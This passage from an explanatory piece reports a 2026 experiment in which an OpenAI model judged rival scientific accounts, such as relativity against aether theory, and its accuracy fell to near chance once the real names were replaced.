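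With modern models, it is even harder to tell whether a correct answer came from weighing the evidence. Developers change the training text, the fine-tuning and the prompts together, as they did with the models that improved on TruthfulQA. The training text also usually contains a correction of the falsehood, so the model could be repeating it.

An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much familiarity can matter. Researchers asked a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation of existing science. Three of the five cases came from history, and the researchers invented the other two. The historical cases included Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's aether theory, and quasicrystals against Linus Pauling's view that they were ordinary crystals grown together.

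The model was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials with the real names. When the researchers replaced the names but kept the statistics on how well each account fitted the data, it was right in 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. Accuracy on quasicrystals, where the famous chemist was wrong, fell from 100 per cent to 50 per cent. Relativity was the exception, at 100 per cent in both versions, because its formula is recognisable whatever letters stand for the variables.
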